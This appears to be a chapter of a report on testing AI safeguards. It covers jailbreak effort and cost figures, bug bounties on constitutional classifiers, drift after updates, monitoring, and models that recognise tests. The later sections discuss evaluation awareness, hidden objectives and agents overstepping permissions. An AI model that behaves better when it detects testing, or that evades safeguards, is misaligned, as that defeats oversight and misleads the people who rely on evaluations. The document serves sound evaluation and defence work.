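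If a determined attacker can eventually get past most safeguards, measuring how much work that takes is more useful than testing whether it is possible. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of tests. The institute had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested, but the effort required varied. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one's safeguards against biological misuse and over 7 hours to break the later one's, about 40 times as long. A pass-or-fail test would have failed both systems and would not have shown the improvement.

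These times depend heavily on who is attacking. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so the figure partly measures how quickly an expert can look up and apply other people's work. The seven-hour attack had to be new, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop one like it. Each figure is also a single result for one system, without a margin of error, so another expert might have needed three hours or twenty to develop the seven-hour attack.

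They also depend on the model and the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies said that his team might need 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and five hours for others. The institute often found models much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological misuse, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

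Access also affects how quickly people find failures. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, easily remove its refusal training and switch off the filters around it, so attacks on these models are very fast. The retailer's customers have only a chat window. A red-teamer who also sees the system prompt and the filter's scores should find failures sooner than they would. If she finds none, that is better evidence for the safeguards than the same result from someone with only the chat window.

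Expert hours also become a worse measure once someone automates the experts' work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Where such a tool works, an attacker may mainly need computing power rather than skilled labour.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, describes tests of four leading models with an automated toolkit that combines known attacks. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested and $24 for one that covered cyber attacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak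 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

That last figure is a lower limit for this toolkit, because the search ended without a success. FAR.AI deliberately withheld some known attacks, and it says its ranking does not certify any model as secure. It also assumed a low-effort attacker, but for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

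A company can use such a price to judge whether an attack is worth an attacker's while, but it also needs to know how widely the attack works. Suppose a buyer would pay £200 for a customer's address, and a method of getting it costs £5,000 to find. An attacker who can use the method on only one customer loses money. If it works on all the retailer's customers, the attacker can sell addresses to 100 buyers, having spent only £50 on each.

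### Constitutional classifiers in 2025

Anthropic has tested its constitutional classifiers with both people and prepared attacks, which makes them a good case for comparing methods. The constitution lists permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. A language model uses it to write training examples, and engineers use those examples to train an input classifier, which checks what users send, and an output classifier, which checks what the model answers. The output classifier scores each answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

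*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty on a prototype. The researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants through the platform HackerOne, and about 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding one method that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They knew the system's architecture and, for most of the programme, could retry once after learning which of their answers had counted. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

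None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and nine answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five.

This is strong evidence about the prototype, but 4,720 hours among 183 people is only about 26 hours each. A single team working for all 4,720 hours could have built on its own discoveries. Participants also earned their money once an answer reached half the full detail, so they had little reason to develop a stronger attack. The most serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A safeguard that refused everything would have done perfectly in the bounty, so a good result means little unless we also know how often the safeguard refuses legitimate requests.

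The bounty also exposed two faults outside the classifiers. One report seemed to have succeeded completely, but the software had kept delivering up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. A test that recorded only the classifier's verdicts would have missed this, since the verdict was correct. The other fault was in the grading, where the best-scoring reports mostly exploited the rubric instead of getting past the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues think many of the answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

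The automated test used a different system. Sharma and colleagues trained improved classifiers on a smaller model, covering only chemical weapons, and tested them on 5,681 prepared attempts whose methods had not been used to generate the training data. The system blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

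The two tests measured different things. In the bounty, people looked for a single method that worked on all ten questions, and nobody found one. The automated test measured the share of prepared attempts that succeeded, which was just under 5%, or up to about 280 attempts. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A universal method would be a disaster even if it were the only success in 5,681 attempts, whereas a few hundred unrelated successes may be of little use to someone who needs reliable answers to a long series of questions. For the retailer, though, each of those successes would be a disclosure.

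The results also can't be combined, because people attacked a system too restrictive to deploy, while the practical system faced only prepared attempts. Sharma and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by replaying a tenth of the bounty's prompts against classifiers made with the improved method. These classifiers did better than the prototype, but participants had written the prompts to beat the prototype and, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody had targeted the new system. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had altered the questions to get them past the classifiers.

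### Later versions

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, all at Anthropic, had people attack four systems that refuse very little ordinary traffic (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
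|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate checks on inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier: judges each answer together with the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage: a cheap classifier passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production: the cheap stage reads the model's internal activations | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

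Four attacks on the previous generation got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. No one in the programme did this against the two later systems, although testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version.

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would still be about 12%. So the improvement from the oldest system to the newest is likely but not certain, and the differences among the three newer systems could easily be due to chance.

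The rate per attempt also depends on how people work. If testers double their total attempts by adding casual ones that find nothing, the rate halves even though the safeguard hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the payments and the questions when they tested the two-stage system, which makes comparison harder. They note that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours, but that figure comes from a single discovery. The quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single one, even if all are equally hard.

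According to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's clean result was accurate for its participants and rules, but it did not establish that no universal jailbreak existed. The production system's clean result is limited in the same way.

### What fixed suites do better

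Cunningham and colleagues still relied on a fixed set of attacks to design the production system, because a separate bounty for every variant would have been far too slow and expensive. They compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, using only testers whose work had never gone into training. They chose the weights for pairs of classifiers using the same data they reported results on, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. For the best combination, though, equal weights did nearly as well.

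Fixed suites are especially good at catching regressions, which are failures that a change introduces or brings back. Suppose the retailer rewrites the agent's system prompt for version 3.3 and reruns 5,000 cases overnight. If 40 cases that version 3.2 passed now fail, the new prompt has probably broken something, and the transcripts will help the retailer find it. A red team's results for the two versions would be harder to compare, because the team would have more practice by its second attempt and might have different members. The suite is also cheap enough to run before every release instead of once a quarter.

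OpenAI combines both kinds of test. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model, and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference that large on the same tests is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to get one of those requests answered.

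The retailer could divide its budget in the same way, running the suite before each release and paying red-teamers to look for new weaknesses. When they find one, the retailer can add several versions of the attack to the suite, so that a later release is less likely to reopen the weakness unnoticed. As with its other test cases, it should withhold some of these versions from the engineers.

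## How long a test result stays valid

The retailer's clean run in May is evidence about the agent as it was on the day of the test. To rely on that result in July, the retailer needs a reason to think customers are still talking to the agent that passed. For the refund rule, an auditor can check that nobody has changed the program. An agent has many more parts that can change, and some belong to other companies.

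### What the result depends on

| Part | Who can change it | A change that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | The model's supplier | A new version trained to be more helpful |
| System prompt | The retailer | A new line telling the agent to refuse less often |
| Filters | The retailer or a supplier | A looser threshold, after complaints about blocked messages |
| Tools | The retailer | Access to delivery records as well as orders |
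| Retrieved data | Anyone who can write to the database | A delivery note that contains a neighbour's address |
| Sampling settings | The retailer or the supplier | More randomness, or less reasoning before each answer |
| Serving software and hardware | The supplier | A compressed copy of the model that runs more cheaply |
| Users | Nobody | A forum post that describes a working attack |

Most of these changes leave the retailer's own code unchanged. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that a product can pass its tests and then get worse with no visible change to the application, which undermines the assumption that it still performs as validated. Changing the system prompt alone can have this effect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network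 X got a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

The amount of reasoning is easy to overlook because it looks like a cost setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. The trained model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned before answering, and to 42% when reasoning was switched off. If the retailer tests its agent with full reasoning and later shortens the reasoning to save money, the May result may no longer apply, even though the model is the same.

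### Why a small update can change unrelated behaviour

Training that makes an agent better at explaining delivery delays can also make it worse at refusing, because the same parameters in a neural network take part in many behaviours. By contrast, a programmer who rewrites the refund system's confirmation email doesn't change the code that checks for a manager.

Qi and colleagues had shown by 2024 that harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers that contained nothing about safety. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests. Every fine-tuned model complied substantially more often than the original. When they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions,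 it lost much less of its safety, so the unfamiliar content or style of the data seems to matter more than the retraining itself.

More recent results are consistent with this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that had complied with none of the harmful requests in a test complied with more than 52% after training on 100 harmless examples. The researchers had even picked examples that conflicted as little as possible with the models' safety training. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice alone cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points in one model and by 31 in another with its reasoning turned off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and with only 35 requests, 19 points is about the smallest drop the test could reliably detect.

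Researchers still dispute why training a model on other tasks can weaken its safeguards. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe one account, in which refusal depends on a small part of the model's parameter space that the new training overwrites. They also cite researchers who doubt that safety and capability are so neatly separated. The effect also varies by model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training made one family of models safer and several others less safe.

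Most of this evidence comes from small open models that researchers retrained without trying to preserve their safety. A large supplier usually retests its model before an update, so the retailer can't use these studies to estimate how often a supplier's update does harm. The studies show that the retailer can't infer from an update's purpose how it will affect disclosures. If the retailer fine-tunes the model itself, it should treat the result as a new model. Even repeating the training on the same data can produce a different model. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, a model complied with either 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests depending only on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training.

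### Changes in hosted models

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how OpenAI's models respond to users who show signs of delusion. They compared their October 2025 results for gpt-5-chat-latest with an earlier benchmark's results from August. Both tests used the same 14 opening prompts, 20-turn conversations with a simulated user, and GPT-5 as the grader. Harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, outweighed helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, by about ten to one in August, but the ratio was roughly reversed in October.

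Fourteen prompts is a small sample, but chance or a difference in method is unlikely to explain such a large change, especially since GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates. The change was also an improvement, so anyone relying on the August test would have thought the model worse than it was. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that such instability makes safety benchmarking "practically for naught", which seems too strong because OpenAI can point a name ending in "latest" at a new version whenever it likes. Customers who can choose a dated version should do so.

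They also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface, which testers normally use, as in the ChatGPT product. The retailer should therefore test through the same chat window its customers use, with every filter in place.

A dated version of a model can still change in behaviour, because the supplier can change the software and hardware that run it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on three faults in 2025 that affected Claude Sonnet 4, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. Customers saw no change in the interface. The paper also cites the best-known early case, in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023.

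### Different answers from the same settings

Before blaming an update for a changed answer, the retailer needs to know how much answers vary when nothing has changed. Answers can vary even when the model's word choice is set not to be random. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes requests in batches, and the calculation for one request can depend on which others share its batch. If two candidate words are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

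Engineers can prevent a model's outputs from varying between runs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a small model, but its first version of the fix cut the number of requests the server could handle by about 61.5%. Customers who rent a model usually can't ask for this fix.

An agent's overall failure rate is steadier across repeated tests than its result on a single task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran agents through the same tasks four times and counted how often they overstepped their permissions. Each model's overall rate barely changed between runs, but on tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in 83–86% of runs on average. So a single clean rerun of a failed case doesn't show that the problem is fixed.

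Kaplan measured this noise by testing each model twice with nothing changed. The two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points on a set of 180 questions, so a 3-point difference between two versions on that test is weak evidence of a real change. Kaplan calculates that a tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to distinguish a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. The retailer's 5,000 cases would be enough only if they weren't variants of a few templates.

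The retailer should also use the same grader before and after an update. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that the choice of grader and prompts can change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning did harm. If the grader misses every hint, comparing the two versions won't show a change in hints, but other grading errors largely cancel out if they are equally common before and after.

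### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

If a company runs its own model, it can store a hash of the parameter file with each test result, along with the software and hardware details recorded by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues' system. An auditor can later check that the file on the live server has the same hash. The company should also hash the system prompt, the filter and the tool settings. Hashing the customer database isn't useful because it changes every minute, so the test suite has to include a variety of records instead.

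A matching hash doesn't prove that the server uses that file for every request. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, and a supplier could use these statements to give outsiders better proof. Without such proof, the retailer has to trust the supplier about which model is running.

It can still test statistically whether the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) set up the problem as a comparison of two samples of answers, where the question is whether they could come from the same model. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method that uses the probabilities behind the answers:

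1. Send the model the single letter "x" ten times and ask for one token in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which are the logarithms of the model's probabilities for them.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's log probability on each date, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups many times and recalculate the difference. If random groups rarely differ as much as the two dates did, the model has probably changed.

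The method works because retraining or compressing a model usually shifts nearly all its parameters, which slightly alters its response even to a prompt as short as "x". In trials on five small models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the earlier method.

Chauvin and colleagues ran hourly checks on 189 services for more than four months. They found likely changes at a rate of 2.2 a year per service at one hosting company, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. If changes come at random times, a service at Fireworks has about a 42% chance of changing at least once during a 91-day quarter, and a service at Chutes about 18%. The method can't distinguish a new model from a harmless software upgrade, so some of these changes may have been upgrades.

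Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers' models, return log probabilities. If the supplier publishes the model's parameters, the retailer can instead run its own copy and compare the service with that, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) and *API-TAIL* (2026) propose. Both use ordinary prompts, which a dishonest supplier would find harder to recognise and treat specially than a prompt containing only "x". But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the 2024 method did no better than chance once a supplier secretly sent a fifth of requests to another model. Different serving software could also make the same model look like a different one.

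The retailer may be able to detect that something changed, but it usually can't tell what changed or why, and a test that shows no difference doesn't rule out a change. Its business partners know even less, because they can see how the agent answers them today but depend on the retailer's records for the agent's version, filters and past behaviour.

### When to test again

AIUC-1's three-month rule sets tests by the calendar, which makes them easy to schedule and audit. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day of a 91-day quarter, it stays in place for about 45 days on average before the next test, even if that test is certain to detect it. If each test has a 50% chance of detecting it, the average rises to about 136 days, because the change often remains in place for another quarter or more.

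The retailer could split the same budget into three smaller tests. The table below assumes that the agent never failed before the change, that every test uses new, independent cases, and that one failure is enough to reveal the problem.

| Failure rate on the suite after the change | Average delay with 5,000 cases a quarter | Average delay with 1,667 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 days | 15 days |
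| 0.1% | 46 days | 22 days |
| 0.02% | 98 days | 92 days |

Monthly testing is much faster at catching large changes. For the rarest failures it hardly helps, since a small test usually misses them.

The alternative is to test whenever something changes. Chishti and colleagues propose that a company write down what the agent must and must not do, group its tests by risk, and adopt an update only if every group meets its own threshold. Separate thresholds stop a gain in one group from hiding a loss in another. They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 coding prompts and found that some newer models broke formatting rules that older ones had followed. In one case, code from the same model passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. They suggest that the supplier changed the model without announcing it, but with three to five runs of each prompt, ordinary randomness is an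 equally good explanation.

*RADE* (2026) recommends running each update on both a permanent set of cases and a new set, and counting how many cases change outcome:

drift = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering, refusing or passing the customer to a person. Comparing outcomes case by case can show changes that don't appear in the pass rate. If 20 cases that used to pass now fail and 20 that used to fail now pass, the pass rate stays the same, but 40 cases have changed. A refusal that now includes a hint about the address still counts as the same outcome, so the retailer also has to grade the content.

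Testing after each change works only if the retailer knows about the change. An hourly check for a changed model can start the full suite automatically, but nothing in the system changes when attackers learn a new trick, so the retailer still needs regular tests. The interval can differ between safeguards. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, followed by assurance about logging and access controls, then governance. This ranking is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the retailer's case. An annual check may be enough for the refund rule if the controls over program changes are sound, but the agent needs more frequent checks.

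### What monitoring adds and misses

Continuous monitoring means checking the agent's real conversations as they happen, usually with a model as the grader. Its great advantage is that the inputs are real, so it covers the husband asking about his wife's parcel, which the adversarial suite leaves out, and attacks that no tester thought of. It also shows how use is changing. If attempts to extract data rise from one conversation in 500 to one in 100, the retailer can expect five times as many disclosures from an unchanged agent.

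Rare failures are hard to find in so much traffic. Suppose the agent discloses data in one conversation in 100,000, or 20 times a month, and the monitor catches 80% of disclosures and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe conversations. It would catch 16 of the 20 disclosures and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Reading all the flagged conversations, at 12 an hour, would take one person about a month of full-time work. If disclosures rose tenfold, the monitor would catch about five a day and raise about 67 false alarms a day. The total number of flags would barely change, so the retailer would have to read them to notice the rise.

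Monitoring also misses any failure that neither the monitor nor a person detects. If the grader doesn't flag hints, the dashboard will show none, and a shopper who never learns of a disclosure can't complain about it. The retailer can estimate how much the monitor misses by planting known disclosures in the stream, as it would with a test grader. A monitor that can't block an answer before the customer sees it will find a disclosure only after the harm has occurred.

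### An update two weeks after a clean test

Suppose the agent passes all 5,000 cases on 14 May, and the supplier replaces the model on 28 May. The next scheduled test is on 13 August, 77 days and about 5 million conversations later. If the new model discloses data in one conversation in 100,000, it will do so about 50 times before anyone runs the suite again. If most of these disclosures are accidents with ordinary customers, the adversarial suite may still miss the problem in August.

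In the best case, the supplier announces the update and keeps the old version available. The retailer stays on the old version, runs the permanent and new cases on the update, and switches only if the results are acceptable. The May result remains relevant until the switch. This arrangement is temporary, since suppliers eventually retire old versions.

If the supplier announces the update on the day it takes effect, the retailer can run the suite overnight. The new model will have served customers for about a day, or about 66,000 conversations, before the results arrive. The retailer could reduce the risk by limiting the agent to general questions until then.

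If the supplier doesn't announce the 28 May change, the retailer's records will show the same version of the agent before and after it. An hourly check could reveal the change within a day if the service returns log probabilities. If it doesn't, the retailer could rerun part of its permanent set every week and count changed outcomes. Suppose it ran all 5,000 cases twice in May and 50 of them, or 1%, changed outcome with no update. If about 3% of the rerun cases now differ from the May results, randomness probably isn't the reason, even if none of the answers is a disclosure. The retailer should then run the full suite and read the cases that changed.

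Without a new test, the May result covers only the first two weeks of the period. The retailer can tell its partners that the agent passed on 14 May. If it knows about the update, it should also tell them that the supplier replaced the model on 28 May and that nobody has tested the agent since.

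## Models that behave differently when tested, and evidence from inside the model

The clean run in May could mislead the retailer's partners if the agent behaves better in tests than with customers, even if the supplier never replaces the model and the retailer changes nothing afterwards. A single test conversation can contain many cues that it is a test, such as a customer called Jane Doe, order number 12345, or a tidy first message that leads straight to a request for someone's address.

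Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It requires only that cues in the prompt lead the model to process tests differently, not that the model is conscious. An agent could recognise every tester and still treat them all like customers, so the May result misleads only if recognition changes what the agent does. Researchers have measured recognition much better than its effects on behaviour.

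### Recognising a test

The most direct way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models questions such as whether a conversation came from a benchmark or a live product. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

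Small differences between these scores mean little. A poor choice of questions lowered a model's score by up to 0.08. The scores also depended on which model wrote the real-use transcripts, because every judge rated those from one Claude model the most lifelike.

Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. The question also introduces the idea of a test, so the answer doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test beforehand.

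Researchers can instead read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and count remarks such as "this looks like a test". This count gives a lower bound on how often a model recognises tests, since it may recognise one without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two Claude models. When the institute asked after the conversation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A company that published only the rates of spontaneous remarks would seem to have reduced the problem.

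A third method looks for recognition in the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. A probe is a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of activations to detect one thing. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one for each of six open models:

1. Give the model 16 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they mention a real user or an AI evaluator.
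2. Subtract the average activations for one kind from the average for the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
3. Score any new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

At each model's best layer, the probe separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Some of that separation may reflect style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chat. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested. The probe's score was almost unrelated to whether an answer contained such a sign, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

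It is hard to know which of the two measures to trust, because nobody can see from outside whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by training a 27-billion-parameter model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then used three families of methods to predict the symbol from earlier activations. The best versions from the three families reached median AUROCs of only 0.63, 0.66 and 0.72 over four sets of prompts, even though the researchers picked them from many versions after seeing the results.

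The symbol is also an imperfect label. The model produced it on 99.7% of questions from a multiple-choice exam but on only 5% of one set of harmful requests, so the symbol seems to depend more on exam format than on the tester's intentions. Some of the poor scores may come from errors in the label. Even so, an auditor couldn't use any of these methods to certify that a model hadn't noticed a test.

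### Acting on the recognition

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change only the recognition, which is difficult. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which a model remarked on a test and the rest of its reasoning. Holding those neurons at their usual values reduced the share of responses containing such remarks from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%.

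In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, refusals of harmful requests fell as well. The model's remarks about being tested accounted for only 4–10% of the fall, so the result does not show that the model had been refusing because it noticed the test. About half of the fall came from a component of the same neurons' output that directly pushes the model towards refusal, so by suppressing "awareness" the researchers had also suppressed part of the refusal mechanism. Earlier experiments that shifted a whole direction in the activations may have the same flaw.

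Other evidence is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing remarks about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which such edits had little or no effect on open models' answers. The effect probably varies with the model and the behaviour, so neither result can be assumed to hold for the retailer's agent.

The retailer can get some evidence without access to the model's internals by comparing realistic tests with artificial ones. It could send the same 1,000 requests twice, once with placeholder names and order numbers and once from accounts with plausible purchase histories. If the agent discloses more in the second set, the artificial tests understate the risk. If the disclosure rates are equal, realism may make no difference, or the agent may have recognised both sets as tests.

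Building tests from real conversations is a good way to make them more realistic, but the tests can retain traces of the model that wrote the original conversation. Li and colleagues examined a technique that removes the last replies from a real conversation and has the tested model write new ones. Even after they replaced nine messages, which model wrote the original still affected how test-like the conversation seemed.

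### Who seems to be asking

Models also respond to the apparent identity of the user, which researchers call user awareness. In August 2026 the non-profit research lab Transluce published *user awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The researchers gave two Claude models tasks that had nothing to do with the user, and varied only the e-mail address, name and background that a coding assistant might have on file. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: ordinary Americans, celebrities from outside AI, well-known people in AI, and invented people with the same AI employers.

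The average effects were small. With the well-known AI people, the models' confidence that they would do what they had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Their estimates of their own chance of solving hard problems were 1.5 points lower, and the grades they gave other answers were 0.11 points lower out of 10. They refused borderline requests about as often with both groups.

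Some individuals had much larger effects. Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, lowered the first kind of confidence by 5.0 points, far outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. That figure is less certain because it was 11 points with her published e-mail address and 3.3 with a constructed one, and a single identity's figure typically varies by about 3 points by chance.

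The pattern isn't specific to Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. When Zhong and colleagues ran all 280 identities on another company's model, GLM-5.2, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell ranked 45th. The models' reasoning rarely revealed these effects. In the main Claude runs, it mentioned a possible test in 1.5% of trials and the user's identity in 0.84%.

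The study can't distinguish whether a model was responding to a safety researcher as a tester or simply as a more demanding reader. It also measured responses to fixed prompts, not conduct in tasks with serious consequences, so it provides no evidence that an agent would guard data from researchers and give it to strangers. But it does give the retailer a reason to check its testers' accounts. Responses to invented employees of AI organisations shifted in the same direction, though by less, so a tester who logs in with a testing company's address may not be treated the way a customer is. Giving testers ordinary-looking accounts takes little effort.

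### Claims that something is absent

An absence claim is a claim that a system lacks a property, such as a hidden objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a May 2026 position paper by Seth and Sankarapu, argues that tests of outputs can't establish such claims. A model that hides a property during tests produces the same results as a model that lacks it.

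Bayes' rule makes the argument precise:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this record if the property is present / chance if it is absent)

If the model hides the property perfectly, the two chances are equal and the fraction is 1, so the tests don't change the odds, whether the retailer runs 5,000 or 5 million of them.

Repeated testing can expose an agent that recognises most tests but not all of them. Suppose an agent would disclose data in 10% of attempts when it takes the other party for a customer, never discloses anything when it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of tests. It would fail one test in 1,000 on average, and its chance of passing 5,000 independent tests would be below 1%. An agent that recognises 99.99% of tests would have a 95% chance of passing them all. No model in the *EvalDetectBench* study came close to that accuracy, which supports the use of testing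 but may not settle the matter.

But a model doesn't need to recognise tests to behave differently during them. It could behave well by default and misbehave only on a cue that tests never contain, such as a database with more than a million customers. How accurately it can tell tests from real use in ambiguous transcripts would then be irrelevant. The argument against relying on a model's outputs as evidence is therefore strongest for a property that depends on a rare and specific condition.

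Seth and Sankarapu sort claims as follows:

| Claim | Evidence from outputs | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or on failures of robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| A capability is present | Sufficient | Not needed |
| No hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| No deception | Insufficient | Needed |

The second row is right, because a model that does something once has shown that it can. The first row is too generous, because a robustness bound is itself a claim of absence, that failures above a certain rate don't exist. Seth and Sankarapu elsewhere limit the point to robustness against specified inputs, and for those a clean run of 5,000 independent cases supports a bound of 0.06%. Even this bound assumes that the model behaves the same way on later inputs from the same source as it did in the tests, and a model that reacts to tests would not. The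 bound also fails against attackers who choose their own inputs, for the reasons that red-teaming exposes. Outputs can therefore support a robustness claim about a stated population of inputs, provided there is a separate reason to think the model doesn't behave differently when tested.

The paper also reviews 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary standards and a vetoed bill. Seth and Sankarapu rated whether an independent party could check the claims each one relies on. They rated 16 amber, meaning partly checkable, and three red, meaning checking would require access outsiders don't have. Singapore's AI Verify got a mix of green and amber because it mostly covers properties that tests can measure. Seth and Sankarapu did not rate the last one, a United Nations resolution.

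This count depends heavily on interpretation. California's SB-53 requires frontier developers to report on catastrophic risks and disclose serious incidents. Seth and Sankarapu rate it red because they read into it an assumption that developers can rule out hidden objectives. Their formula compares the access that the accepted evidence requires with the access outsiders can get, so a law that accepts test results and documents should rate much better. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text, and they acknowledge that many regulators may deliberately ask for a sound process instead of a verified outcome. The review is good evidence that these instruments accept mostly tests and paperwork, but weaker evidence that they demand proof that something, such as a hidden objective, is absent.

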